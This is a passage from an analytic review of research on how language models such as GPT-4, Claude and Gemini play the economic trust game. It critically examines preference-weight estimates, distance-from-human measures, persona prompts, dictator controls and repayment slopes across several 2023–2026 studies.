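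One explanation is that the model divides the gain equally. The investment created 100 dollars of new money, and each player ends up 50 dollars better off. Another is that the model follows a rule from a different version of the game. In the original experiment both players started with ten dollars, so returning two thirds of the amount received equalized their payoffs. Descriptions of that version are common in economics texts, so a model might repeat that version's fair split without accounting for the fact that the trustee here starts with nothing. A single investment size can't distinguish these explanations, because both imply a return of 100 dollars.

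Xie and colleagues report trustee results only for an investment of 50 dollars. Their study therefore can't show whether any of the five models returns more when the investor sends more, or whether later models also return a smaller share at 100 dollars, as GPT-4 did.

### Do the models maximise the average payoff?

Mei and colleagues conclude that the chatbots act as if they were maximising the average of their own and their partner's payoffs. They assume that a player values an outcome at

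b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff,

where b is the weight on the player's own money. A selfish player has b = 1, a completely selfless one has b = 0, and a player with b = 0.5 cares only about the joint total.

For each value of b, the researchers found the choice that would be best against human partners and measured the proportion by which each actual choice fell short of it. They squared these shortfalls and averaged them, first within each game and then across games. The best value of b, the one with the smallest average, was 0.5 for both chatbots and 0.6 for people.

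The investor's choices fit this account poorly. A player with a weight of b = 0.5 values an investment of s at (100 + 2s)/2, which is 100 for sending half and 150 for sending everything. Such a player should send everything, which GPT-4 apparently never did. A model that sends 50 gets a third less than the maximum value, a squared error of 0.11, which is the figure Xie and colleagues report for GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral. Of the weights they tried, 0.5 has the smallest error for these models, but it predicts an investment twice as large as the models made.

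Mei and colleagues also had GPT-4 play a gambling game in which a player opens up to 100 boxes and loses everything if one of them contains a bomb. GPT-4 most often opened 50, the number with the highest expected payoff, and the researchers describe it as risk-neutral. If it is also risk-neutral in the trust game, caution does not explain why a model that gives weight to the joint total sends only half.

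A weight of b = 0.5 fits any behaviour by the trustee, because the amount returned doesn't change the joint total. The error at b = 0.5 is therefore 0.00 for people and for every model in both studies, and it would be 0.00 even for a trustee who kept everything. The same happens in the dictator game, and these automatic zeros push the average across games towards 0.5.

Mei and colleagues also estimate b by a second method, which assumes that players choose more valuable outcomes more often but not always. For trustees, this gives 0.504 for people, 0.496 for GPT-4 and 0.488 for GPT-3.5. They take the lower numbers as evidence that the models are less selfish. Small differences in b can mean large differences in behavior. With b = 0.496, a return of 150 dollars is about three times as likely as a return of nothing. At exactly 0.5, every return is equally likely and the average is 75 dollars.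 An estimate below 0.5 therefore means only that the player returned more than half on average. Llama, which returned 75 dollars, has an estimate of 0.500.

### What the curved form implies

Mei and colleagues recognise that the linear form ignores how the players divide the total. They therefore also use a curved form, in which the value of an outcome is

(b × √own payoff + (1 − b) × √partner's payoff)².

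Because of the square roots, an extra dollar counts for more when it goes to the poorer player. For a fixed total, the best division satisfies

own payoff / partner's payoff = (b / (1 − b))².

With b = 0.5 the ratio is 1, so a trustee who weighs both players' payoffs equally returns 50 dollars and each ends with 100. Returning 100 dollars leaves the trustee with 50 and the investor with 150, a ratio of one third. This requires b = 0.37, which means the trustee puts 37% of the weight on their own payoff and 63% on the investor's.

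The published estimates agree with this calculation. Xie and colleagues report 0.368 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.381 for GPT-4o, and Mei and colleagues report 0.395 for GPT-4 and 0.300 for GPT-3.5. The human estimate is 0.475. When the formula can distinguish generous from selfish trustees, the models act as if the investor's money mattered more than their own, so the formula no longer supports the claim that they weigh both payoffs equally.

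These weights depend on which money the researchers count. Their total is 200 dollars because it includes the 50 that the investor never sent. If they counted only the 150 dollars that the trustee divides, equal weights would imply a return of 75, which is Llama's usual answer. In the published estimates, however, Llama has a weight of 0.435 and seems to favour the investor. Counting all the money makes sense if players care about how much each of them has at the end. But a model that answers "half" may just be dividing the amount mentioned in the question.

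The weight also rises with the size of the investment. Applying the formula to GPT-4's most common returns gives b = 0.23 after an investment of 10 dollars, 0.37 after 50 and 0.50 after 100. If GPT-4 had a stable preference of this form, b would be the same for every investment. The weight estimated at 50 dollars therefore mostly restates the average return at 50 dollars, and I would not use it to predict what GPT-4 does at other amounts.

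The curved form also does not explain why investors send half. If human trustees return 40% of what they receive, an investor who sends 50 dollars ends with 110 and the trustee with 90, which has a value of about 100 at equal weights. Sending everything leaves them with 120 and 180, which has a value of about 148, so the investor should still send everything.

### Narrow answers

People's choices in the trust game have several peaks, while a model's answers cluster around one or two. Mei and colleagues warn against making too much of this, because asking one person the same question 30 times might also produce 30 similar answers. This defence is fair if the model stands for one person, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to use the model in place of a population. Mei and colleagues also worry about a loss of diversity when one model makes decisions for huge numbers of users.

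Xie and colleagues therefore also test whether a model reproduces the whole human distribution. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the answers in one distribution would have to move to match the other. If half of all people send nothing and half send 100, a model that always sends 50 has the right average but a distance of 50. A model that picks amounts from 0 to 100 at random has a distance of only 25.

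Across all the games, the five leading models were at a distance of 20 to 24 from people. They were mostly much closer to one another. Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large 2 were only 4.5 apart, although Gemini 1.5 Pro was about as far from the other models as from people. Of the 17 models that Xie and colleagues tested, a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was the closest to people, at 17. The researchers think this is because its answers were relatively varied. The later version gave less varied answers as a trustee, so updates had not made GPT-3.5 more like a population.

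### Models from 2025 and 2026

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, all released in July 2026. The task most like the earlier studies gave a model the rules of a game and asked for its first move. The paper presented this as a test of how well models simulate people, so it scored the answers by their distance from human choices. The table gives these distances for some of the models, on a scale where the full range of possible choices is 100.

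| Model | Distance from people as investor | Distance from people as trustee |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.1 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.9 | 37.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.1 | 26.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 19.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 57.8 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 29.5 |
| Socrates-Llama3-8B-SFT | 5.5 | 5.6 |

Newer models do not consistently behave more like people. Claude Opus 5 behaved slightly less like people than Opus 4.6 did as an investor, but slightly more like them as a trustee. Related models can also differ greatly, as GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol do in the investor's role.

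Gemini 3.1 Flash's distance of 57.8 suggests that it sent everything almost every time, unlike any of the leading models of 2024. If people send about 44 dollars on average, a model that always sent everything would have a distance of about 56, and one that always sent nothing would have a distance of about 44. Smaller distances usually don't show whether a model sent too much, too little or the same amount too often.

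A version of Socrates, a small model that researchers had trained further on social science survey data, was the closest to people in both roles. However, it had the largest average error of all 20 models when predicting a particular person's next move from their earlier ones, and it got none of the questions in an economics contest right. A model can have a small distance from people because its answers are widely scattered, as theirs are, so the smallest distance doesn't mean that a model understood the players best.

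General-purpose models seem to describe the variety in human choices better than they reproduce it in their own answers. Huang and colleagues also asked models to write out the whole distribution of human choices in a single reply. Averaged over the games, Claude Opus 5's description was 8.9 away from the human distribution, while the distribution built from its separate answers was 26.7 away. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 6.5 and 24.9. Information about individual players can also help. GPT-4.1's distance from people was 47.1 when it saw only the investor's instructions, but 2.3 when it predicted investors' next choices from their earlier rounds. Its predictions for individual investors were still wrong by 21 points on average.

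Jackson and colleagues tried to recover the missing variety by changing the prompt. They gave a model a short list of traits, each with a level from 1 to 5, such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5", and asked it to play. They called each list of levels a type vector. They compared the resulting choices with 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people in ten game roles, and looked for the vectors that produced choices closest to the human ones.

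Risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust were enough for a close match. With five levels each, these three traits allow 125 profiles. Risk aversion was particularly useful in the trust game, which makes sense because an investor's payoff depends on what the trustee does.

These results can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, because the prompt now tells the model how trusting or cautious to be, and the researchers select the profiles that best fit the human data. A good fit shows that a model can produce the range of human choices when instructed, but it is little evidence of what the model does without instructions. Jackson and colleagues add that it doesn't establish that the traits in the prompt are people's actual motives.

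## Models given human personas, and games that separate trust from generosity

Researchers can also vary a model's answers by giving it a full persona. Xie, Chen and colleagues (not the same team as Xie, Liu and colleagues, who compared five model families without personas) did this with the trust game and several variants in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024). They concluded that GPT-4's trust behavior closely resembles that of people. One of their variants gives a reason to doubt this, because GPT-4 sent almost as much money when the rules offered no return.

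### Fifty-three invented people

Xie, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 53 biographies from a template with fields for name, age, gender, address, job and background. One character is a 28-year-old software engineer in New York who enjoys complex algorithms, and another is a 35-year-old chef in Miami who loves to host dinner parties. They put each biography into a prompt with the rules of the game. The sample prompts also include instructions for the model to forget that it is an AI and act as a human being.

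Before naming an amount, the model had to write out its character's beliefs, desires and intentions. This format comes from a framework for designing software agents, in which a belief is what the agent takes to be true, a desire is what it wants, and an intention is what it has decided to do.

The eleven models, from 2022 and 2023, were GPT-4, four other OpenAI models, and three sizes each of the open models Llama 2 and Vicuna. All ran at temperature 1.

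Cox's human investors, the benchmark, sent an average of 5.97 dollars out of 10, and GPT-4's personas sent 6.9 dollars. An earlier version of the paper, *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behaviors?* (2024), gives 5.9 dollars for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. The two versions together imply about 4.2 dollars for the largest Vicuna model. The smallest Vicuna sent the most, and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 sent the least. The smallest Llama 2 often named amounts outside the range its 10 dollars allowed.

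Text-davinci-003 came closer to the human average than GPT-4 did. The models also differed greatly in how much their transfers varied, even though they were given the same 53 biographies. The smallest Vicuna's transfers were widely spread, as people's are, but those of the two larger Llama 2 models stayed close together.

With personas, GPT-4 sent a surprisingly high average of 69% of its money. Without a persona, in the experiments by Mei and colleagues, it sent about 46% on average and apparently never more than half. The wording and perhaps the model version also differed, so the personas may not explain the whole increase, but the gap is a reason not to treat either figure as GPT-4's natural level of trust.

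### The dictator control

The dictator control measures generosity alone. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), a study of language models in giving games, points out that a gift cannot be strategic when the recipient has no say in the outcome.

Xie, Chen and colleagues gave their personas both games. GPT-4 sent 6.9 dollars in the trust game and 6.3 in the control, while Cox's participants sent 6.0 and 3.6. GPT-4 therefore sent 0.6 dollars more when the partner could pay some back, and people sent 2.4 dollars more (2.34 before rounding).

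The table adds two other human experiments. The amounts are out of 10, so the figures from Ashraf and colleagues, whose investors had 100 units, are divided by ten.

| Players | Sent when a return is possible | Sent when it is not | Premium | Premium as a share of the trust-game transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personas | 6.9 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 9% |
| Cox, 2004 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 40% |
| Cox, earlier experiment | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 3% |
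| Ashraf and colleagues | 4.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 47% |

In the trust game, GPT-4 sent on average less than a dollar more than Cox's 2004 investors, but it would have given over 90% of what it sent even if the trustee could not repay. This suggests that the two groups sent similar amounts for different reasons. A researcher who used GPT-4 to predict what happens when trustees lose the ability to repay would forecast that transfers fall by about a tenth, but among Cox's participants they fell by two fifths.

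Cox's earlier experiment found a small premium among people, much closer to GPT-4's, but the larger study by Ashraf and colleagues found a substantial one.

The estimates of the premium are also imprecise. Xie, Chen and colleagues report a p-value of 0.05 for GPT-4's premium, using a test that counts only differences in one direction. The published p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of about −0.1 to 1.3 dollars for GPT-4 and about 0.4 to 4.3 dollars for Cox's participants. These intervals overlap, so this comparison alone cannot establish that GPT-4's premium is smaller. The difference in the control, 6.3 dollars against 3.6, is much clearer. The test for GPT-4 also treats the two sets of personas as unrelated, although the same 53 characters played both games. Comparing each character with itself would probably have given a more precise estimate.

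The p-values for the other models are hard to interpret. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters has a p-value of 0.03, which looks like better evidence than GPT-4's, yet Xie, Chen and colleagues cite this model as one that did not send more when a return was possible. Presumably it sent more in the control, and they ran each test in the direction of the observed difference.

### Two flaws in the comparison

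The control prompt gives the rules of the trust game without the clause about returning money, but it never states that the other player cannot return any. Because the rules are otherwise the same, a model might respond as if a return were still possible. In that case, some of the 6.3 dollars reflects trust, and the true premium is larger than 0.6. A control prompt stating that no return was possible would settle this.

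The other flaw is that the prompts for the models mention no money for the partner, whereas both players in Cox's experiment started with 10 dollars. Someone who wants equal payoffs and knows the partner can't return anything would give nothing in Cox's version. In the models' version, the same person would give 2.50 dollars, which is tripled and leaves both players with 7.50. A preference for equal payoffs could therefore raise GPT-4's gifts without making it more generous than people. The results from Ashraf and colleagues count against this explanation, since their recipients also started with nothing and received only 24% of the giver's money.

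How well these results support the paper's conclusion depends on what counts as resembling people. Xie, Chen and colleagues use "behavioral alignment" to mean similarity in the factors that affect behaviour and in how behaviour changes over time. In the dictator control, they test whether the model, like people, sends more when a return is possible. GPT-4 passes, although the extra amount it sends is a quarter of the human one. This is a reasonable first test of whether a model responds to the rules, but it is too weak to show that a model can replace people in an experiment, where the size of an effect usually matters.

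### Measuring the expected return directly

With the control, researchers infer a model's expectation from the difference between two transfers. They can also ask the model directly, as Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) did with 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026 in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*. They showed a model five past transactions and asked what share the next trustee would return. A program then generated five new returns that matched the model's answer on average, and the researchers repeated the question with these, continuing for 30 rounds. Since the model saw only five transactions each time, the influence of the starting values faded and the model's own expectation remained.

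GPT-4.1's expectations came closest to the human figures, which have a mean of 37.2%. An investor who expects to get back that share of the tripled money expects to gain about 12 cents per dollar sent (3 × 0.372 − 1 ≈ 0.12). GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast expected less than the human mean. A model that expects less than a third back expects to lose money, so profit can't explain why it would send any.

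These answers are forecasts that a model made in the role of a behavioural economist, and a model playing the investor might not act on them. The human benchmark, from Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis, also measures what trustees returned rather than what investors expected. Ashraf and colleagues asked their human investors how much they expected back, but Xie, Chen and colleagues did not ask their personas this.

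### What the written reasons can prove

Xie, Chen and colleagues argue that when a model's written beliefs, desires and intentions fit the amount it sends, this is evidence that it isn't sending positive amounts at random. One GPT-4 persona sent all 10 dollars and wrote of a strong belief in the goodness of humanity. Another, an analyst, sent 5 dollars and wrote that it had no information about the other player.

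*The AI in the Mirror* (2025), a study of models in a game about contributing to a group fund, objects that earlier research found such reasoning to be an unreliable guide to behaviour. Because models learn from human writing, they can write a sensible-sounding justification for almost any amount. The justification comes before the amount, so it may well influence it, but a good fit between the two doesn't show that it did. A researcher could test this by editing the reasons, for example replacing optimism about the partner with doubt, and checking whether the amount changes.

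A simpler test for randomness is to repeat the game in separate conversations. If the analyst sends 5 dollars in nearly every one of 50 conversations and the optimist sends 10, the amounts depend on the biography, regardless of the stated reasons.

Some of the published reasons fit generosity better than trust. After an instruction to trust the other player, a doctor persona sent all 10 dollars and said it expected nothing back. A teacher persona did the same in the ordinary trust game and presented the gift as a lesson in generosity. A software engineer persona also sent everything, but said it believed the partner would return at least the original amount. These examples show that GPT-4 can describe both motives, but not how common each one is or which of them determined the transfers. The dictator control is better evidence on those questions.

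Having to give reasons may also have changed the transfers. Mei and colleagues found that asking for an explanation made chat models more generous, mainly in the dictator game. Xie, Chen and colleagues required reasons from every persona, so they had no condition without them. Adding an instruction to think step by step raised GPT-4's average transfer by only 2 cents, but GPT-4 was already writing out its reasons before that.

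### Trust as a gamble

In two further games, the investor chooses whether to trust the partner instead of choosing an amount to send. If the investor doesn't trust, each player gets 10 dollars. If the investor trusts and the partner honours that trust, each gets 15. If the partner doesn't honour it, the investor gets 8 and the partner 22. The partner decides between these last two outcomes in the first game, while in the second the outcome is random. In both games, the prompt states the probability p that trusting leads to 15 dollars each.

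An investor who cares only about expected money trusts when

15p + 8(1 − p) ≥ 10, which simplifies to p ≥ 2/7, or about 29%.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-003 generally trusted more often as p rose, and GPT-4's results were the closest to people's. The 13-billion-parameter Vicuna did not show this pattern. One GPT-4 persona, a police officer, refused when p was 10% because of the risk and accepted when p was 90%.

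The likeness to people is weaker evidence than it appears, because the human and model results come from different procedures. In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's human study, each person named the lowest probability at which they would trust. Someone who named 50% was counted as trusting at 60% and above, so the human curve cannot fall as the probability rises. The models answered yes or no at ten separate probabilities, so their curves could fall. A rising curve therefore shows that a model's answers are consistent, but only the curve's height and steepness can show that they are human-like.

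Another pair of games compares trusting a person with an ordinary bet. In both, the player can take a guaranteed $5 or accept a 46% chance of $10. The bet involves nobody else. In the trust version, a partner also receives $10 if the player wins, or $20 if the player loses. In the human study, 54% of people trusted the partner and 29% took the bet. For GPT-4's personas, the figures were 72% and 21%.

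Xie, Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to a preference for trusting other people, which they describe as human-like. But the two games also differ in what the partner earns. Refusing to trust leaves the partner with nothing, while trusting gives the partner an expected 0.46 × 10 + 0.54 × 20 = 15.40 dollars. A player who wants the partner to earn money therefore has good reason to trust, even though the player's own expected payoff is only 4.60 dollars. GPT-4's gap of 51 percentage points is about twice the human gap of 25. Together with the dictator control, this suggests that GPT-4's personas give unusual weight to the partner's earnings, though the word "trust" in the prompt may also have made them more likely to choose that option.

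### Seven rounds with the same partner

Xie, Chen and colleagues also had 16 pairs of GPT-4 personas and 16 pairs of GPT-3.5 personas play repeated trust games. The investor received a fresh 10 dollars each round, and each new prompt included the result of the previous round. They compared the results with 16 human pairs from an experiment by Cochard and colleagues and looked for three patterns that they considered typical of people.

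| Pattern | GPT-4 pairs | GPT-3.5 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The trustee usually returns more than the investor sent | 14 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| The share returned stays roughly stable between rounds | 14 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| The amounts do not fluctuate often | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Most GPT-4 trustees therefore usually returned more than a third of what they received, so their investors made money. The paper doesn't report these counts for the human pairs, which makes it hard to judge how human-like 14 out of 16 is. The earlier version of the paper gave different counts, reporting the stable share in all 16 GPT-4 pairs and in 11 of the GPT-3.5 pairs.

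The published transcript of one GPT-4 pair shows how a trustee decided how much to return. The last column gives the return that would have left both players with equal amounts in that round.

| Round | Sent | Received | Returned | Return that equalizes payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 21 | 10.50 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 24 | 12 | 11 |
| 5 | 9 | 27 | 13.50 | 13 |
| 6 | 10 | 30 | 15 | 15 |

The trustee returned exactly half each time. In round 4, it noted in its written reasons that the investor had kept 2 dollars, then described 12 dollars each as a fair split. But the investor ended the round with 14 dollars and the trustee with 12, because the trustee divided only the money it held and ignored what the investor had kept. In its own reasons for that round, the investor mistakenly put the usual return at half the amount invested, when it was one and a half times that amount. Its transfers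 kept rising anyway, which would be a strange response to losing half the money each round.

None of the published prompts for this game specifies the number of rounds. The folk theorem implies that a selfish trustee may repay as long as another round seems likely. These returns could therefore reflect kindness, a habit of splitting things in half, or self-interest.

### A different partner, or an order to trust

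In another set of trials, Xie, Chen and colleagues changed a few words about the partner. GPT-4 sent an average of 7.5 dollars to a partner described as female and 6.7 to one described as male. This difference of 0.8 dollars is larger than the extra amount GPT-4 sent when the partner could return money. Most of the other models also sent more to women.

Most models sent more to a human partner than to a language model. The largest Vicuna sent 4.6 dollars to humans and 3.4 to language models. But the two prompts differ in more than the partner's identity. The researchers described the human partner by adding a sentence to the biography saying that the other player was a real person, whereas they rewrote the rules for the machine partner and called it "a complicated LLM". The word "complicated" alone might make a partner seem less predictable.

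Xie, Chen and colleagues also added an order to the biography, saying that the character either needed to trust the other player or must not. Only a few models, including GPT-4, sent more when told to trust and less when told not to. Most sent less when told not to trust, and text-davinci-003 fell from 5.9 to 4.6 dollars. They conclude that trust is easier to undermine than to enhance. That may be true, but "must not" is stronger than "need to", and a model that already sends 7 of its 10 dollars has more room to go down than up.

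The amounts the models sent when told not to trust the other player are perhaps more telling. Text-davinci-003 still sent nearly half its money. If a transfer is mostly a gift, being told not to trust the recipient is no reason to withhold it.

### Rebuilding the original experiment with newer models

All of these results come from models that their makers have since replaced. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer ones, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek V3.2. Many are the smaller, cheaper models in their families, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026. The researchers rebuilt twelve well-known human experiments with simulated participants, including Berg and colleagues' trust game, with and without the social history.

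Liu and colleagues then ran the statistical tests of the original studies on the simulated data and scored how far the two sets of results supported the same conclusion. In its simplest form, the score is

π_h × π_a + (1 − π_h) × (1 − π_a),

where π_h is the probability, given the human data, that an effect exists, and π_a is the same probability given the simulated data. If the human data make an effect 90% likely and the simulated data make it 20% likely, the score is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. A score of 1 means certain agreement.

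Four of the models averaged 0.352 on the trust game and 0.968 on a study of how people judge the side effects of an action. Poor knowledge of the trust game is unlikely to explain the low score, because the game is famous. DeepSeek V3.2 correctly identified its source in 95% of runs and still scored only 0.293. Rewording the materials barely changed the average, which suggests that the models were not relying on memorised phrases.

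A low score does not show whether the models sent too much or too little. The original result is also hard to score models against, because there was only weak evidence that the social history affected Berg and colleagues' players. Liu and colleagues' scoring distinguishes positive from negative effects, but uncertain human evidence can produce a low score even when the simulated effect is in the right direction. The score of 0.352 is evidence that these models do not reliably reproduce the experiment's statistical conclusions, but it gives little information about how close their average transfers were to the human players'.

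### What a biography adds, and what comes with it

*HumanStudy-Bench* also varies the persona while keeping the task the same. Some simulated participants were given no identity, and others were told only to act as a human participant. A third group also had an age, gender and education matching the original sample, and a fourth had a life story as well. The table averages the published scores over the ten models. The strategic games are the trust game, a prisoner's dilemma, a number-guessing contest and a set of bargaining games.

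| Description in the prompt | All twelve studies | Four strategic games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Human participant | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Age, gender and education | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Life story as well | 0.42 | 0.31 |

Basic demographic facts raised scores slightly across all the studies, with nine of the ten models improving. In the strategic games, these facts made no difference on average, and nine models scored lower with a life story than with demographic facts alone. The tenth scored the same.

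One reason may lie in the life stories, which a language model wrote. The sample story describes a landscape architect whose neighbours know him as reliable and generous, and the instructions for writing the stories include an example answer about a pharmacist who loves to help people. Xie, Chen and colleagues print similar biographies, including those of a compassionate paediatrician and a police officer devoted to his community. If the prompt describes a generous man and the model then sends 10 dollars, the result may show only that the model followed the description.

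Even a biography without such adjectives carries associations. Yan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 different descriptions of the players and found that a model of stereotypes about warmth and competence predicted the trustworthiness GPT-4.1 attributed to them. Differences between personas may therefore reflect common beliefs about nurses or bankers, which can differ from how nurses and bankers play. Researchers can also specify the motive directly, as *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) did with selfish and unselfish personas.

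Finally, GPT-4 invented the 53 characters, so they are not a sample of any population, while the 5.97 dollars came from American students. Matching that average would be partly a coincidence, because a different set of biographies could raise or lower GPT-4's figure. Running the same games with no biography, with only demographic facts, and with a full life story would show how much of GPT-4's 6.9 dollars came from its characters.

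## Models playing both roles: how repayment responds to the amount entrusted

When a model plays both the investor and the trustee, the transfers vary from game to game, so researchers can check whether the trustee returns more after a larger transfer. They cannot learn this from a single question about 50 dollars. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, by Jiamin Ou and colleagues, is the most detailed study of this kind. Its results depend heavily on how one measures repayment.

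### Three games in a chat window

Ou and colleagues typed their prompts by hand into the public websites of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (Google's chatbot, since renamed Gemini) between November 2023 and January 2024, because they wanted to see the models as ordinary users encountered them. This meant they could not set the temperature or even know it, since the companies did not disclose it.

The rules match those of the Utrecht experiment with 82 women, so the researchers could compare the models with people. Each player starts with 12 points, and the investor sends 0, 4, 8 or 12. The models played three versions: a single round, six rounds with the same partner, and up to six rounds with a die that ends the game early if it shows a six. The die version lasts about four rounds on average (1 + 5/6 + (5/6)² + … + (5/6)⁵).

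Even with the die, no game can go beyond round six, so the prediction for selfish players is zero in all three versions. Ou and colleagues still expected larger amounts in the longer games, where players have more reason to build trust.

Each model first answered questions about the rules, and wrong answers were corrected with worked examples. The model then played against itself, first without a persona and later as a selfish or an unselfish player. This produced roughly 600 to 700 one-round games for each model and persona, and 330 to 500 games for each of the longer versions.

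### A share of what?

In the one-round game, all three models sent about half of their points, as the women did. Claude sent slightly more than the other two. The models differed more from the women as trustees. The women returned an average of 17%, while Claude returned about 23%, Bard about 27% and ChatGPT-4 about 32%, as inferred from the published comparisons.

These percentages are lower than most others in the trust game literature because Ou and colleagues divide by everything the trustee holds, including the trustee's own 12 points, while other studies usually divide by the amount received. After a transfer of 8, the trustee receives 24 points and holds 36. A return of 17% is about 6 points (26% of the amount received), so the investor loses about 2. A return of 32% is about 11.5 points (48% of the amount received), so the investor gains about 3.5. Claude's 23% would return about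 8.3 points, so the investor would almost exactly break even.

The example is approximate. The published percentages are averages over all transfers, and the trustees may have returned a different share after a transfer of 8. The share of the trustee's holdings that the investor needs back to break even also rises with the transfer, from 17% after sending 4 to 22% after 8 and 25% after 12.

For this reason, the average share depends on the investors as well as the trustees. Take a trustee who always repays exactly what the investor sent. If half the investors send nothing and half send 12 points, this trustee's average share is 12.5%. If half send 4 and half send 8, it is 19.4%, even though the average transfer is 6 points in both cases.

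The women's transfers had about twice the standard deviation of any model's, so some of the gap between 17% and the models' figures could come from women who received nothing and therefore returned nothing. After full transfers, the women returned 11.5 of their 48 points, or 24%, about the same as Claude's overall average. Differences in the transfers might explain much of Claude's lead over people, but probably not all of ChatGPT-4's 15-percentage-point lead. Comparing returns at each transfer size would show how much they explain.

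### How steep is the repayment curve?

Ou and colleagues also estimated how the share that trustees returned changed with the share that investors sent in the six-round game. The estimate for people was 0.32, meaning that an investor who sent 10 percentage points more of the endowment got back about 3 percentage points more of the trustee's holdings. For the models without personas, the estimates were 0.02 for ChatGPT-4, 0.03 for Bard and 0.10 for Claude.

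The researchers explain these numbers as slopes, although the published table labels them correlation coefficients. The label must be wrong, because one of the human figures is 1.43 and a correlation, unlike a slope, can't exceed 1.

A slope near zero suggests that the models barely responded to how much the investor entrusted, but this is again hard to judge from the measure. The table shows three simple rules a trustee might follow, with the share of the trustee's holdings in brackets.

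| Amount sent | Trustee holds | Repay exactly what was sent | Equalize payoffs | Return a quarter of holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 4 (17%) | 8 (33%) | 6 (25%) |
| 8 | 36 | 8 (22%) | 16 (44%) | 9 (25%) |
| 12 | 48 | 12 (25%) | 24 (50%) | 12 (25%) |
| Slope | | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |

The first slope is the increase in the share returned divided by the increase in the share sent. The share returned rises from 0.167 to 0.25, an increase of 0.083, and the share sent rises from one third to one, an increase of 0.667, so the slope is 0.125. A straight line fitted through all three points has the same slope.

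Exact repayment therefore produces a slope of only 0.125, although the trustee returns three times as much after a transfer of 12 as after a transfer of 4. Claude's slope of 0.10 is a little below this. A trustee with a slope of zero can also return more after larger transfers, as the one in the last column does by returning 6, then 9, then 12 points.

But that trustee rewards small transfers best. The investor gains 2 points by sending 4, gains 1 by sending 8, and only breaks even by sending 12. The trustee returns 50% of what it receives in the first case, 37.5% in the second, and 33% in the third. Bard and ChatGPT-4, with slopes close to zero, probably behaved similarly. If so, they resemble the GPT-4 that Mei and colleagues tested, which also returned a smaller share of larger transfers.

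ChatGPT-4 returned 51% of its holdings in the first round of the six-round game. This share and the model's tiny slope suggest that it split whatever it held in half. After a transfer of 12, that leaves both players with 24 points, but after a transfer of 4, the trustee keeps 12 of its 24 points and the investor ends with 20. The GPT-4 trustee in the repeated game of Xie, Chen and colleagues made the same mistake.

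The human slope also needs careful interpretation, because it is above 0.25, the slope for a trustee who equalizes payoffs, even though people rarely return that much. This may be partly because the slope includes rounds with no transfer. If it does, and all four transfer amounts are equally common, the slope would be 0.24 for a trustee who repays exactly the amount sent and 0.48 for one who equalizes payoffs, and the human slope falls between these values.

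Another reason is that investors in a repeated game learn whom to trust. Suppose one trustee always returns 10% of their holdings and another always returns 50%. Once their investors notice, they send 4 points to the first trustee and 12 to the second. Between the two pairs, the share returned rises by 0.40 and the share sent rises by 0.667, which gives a slope of 0.6 even though neither trustee responds to the size of the transfer. A slope estimated over all pairs can therefore be steep because investors adjust to trustees. The women did adjust, while the models playing investor mostly did not, so the gap between 0.32 and the models' slopes may be due as much to the investors' behavior as to the trustees'.

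### Do the models respond to the game and to each other?

In the first of the six rounds, the women sent about 65% of their points, up from about half in the one-round game, and returned 34% of their holdings, twice the one-round share. Claude also raised its opening transfer, from about 50% to over 60%, but Bard and ChatGPT-4 still sent about half. Only ChatGPT-4 returned a clearly larger share in the first round than in the one-round game. Bard's share fell to about 18%, and Claude's was about 21%.

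The next table gives the slopes for models without personas. The investor's slope measures how much the transfer changes with the share the trustee returned in the previous round. The trustee's slope measures how much the share returned changes with the share sent. The women did not play the version with the die.

| Player | Investor, six rounds | Trustee, six rounds | Investor, die | Trustee, die |
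|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.43 | 0.32 | not measured | not measured |
| Bard | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 | −0.15 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.11 |
| Claude | −0.23 | 0.10 | −0.14 | 0.06 |

Women who got back 10 percentage points more sent about 14 percentage points more in the next round. No model increased the amount it sent by nearly as much, and Claude sent less after a generous return in both versions of the game.

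Bard's slopes change sign between the two versions, though the die changes the players' incentives only a little. Ou and colleagues conclude that such responses are probably random rather than a stable characteristic of the models. This fits Bard better than Claude, whose slopes have the same sign in both versions. Claude's behaviour as an investor seems to have been consistent but the opposite of people's.

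Personas did not make the trustees' slopes much more stable. Unselfish ChatGPT-4 had a slope of only 0.03 over six fixed rounds but 0.28 with the die, the closest any model came to the human 0.32. Selfish ChatGPT-4 went from −0.05 over six fixed rounds to 0.16 with the die, and unselfish Claude went from 0.04 to −0.13. Ou and colleagues consider ChatGPT-4 more stable with a persona than without one. Its slopes as a selfish investor, 0.11 and 0.13, support this, but its trustee slopes do not.

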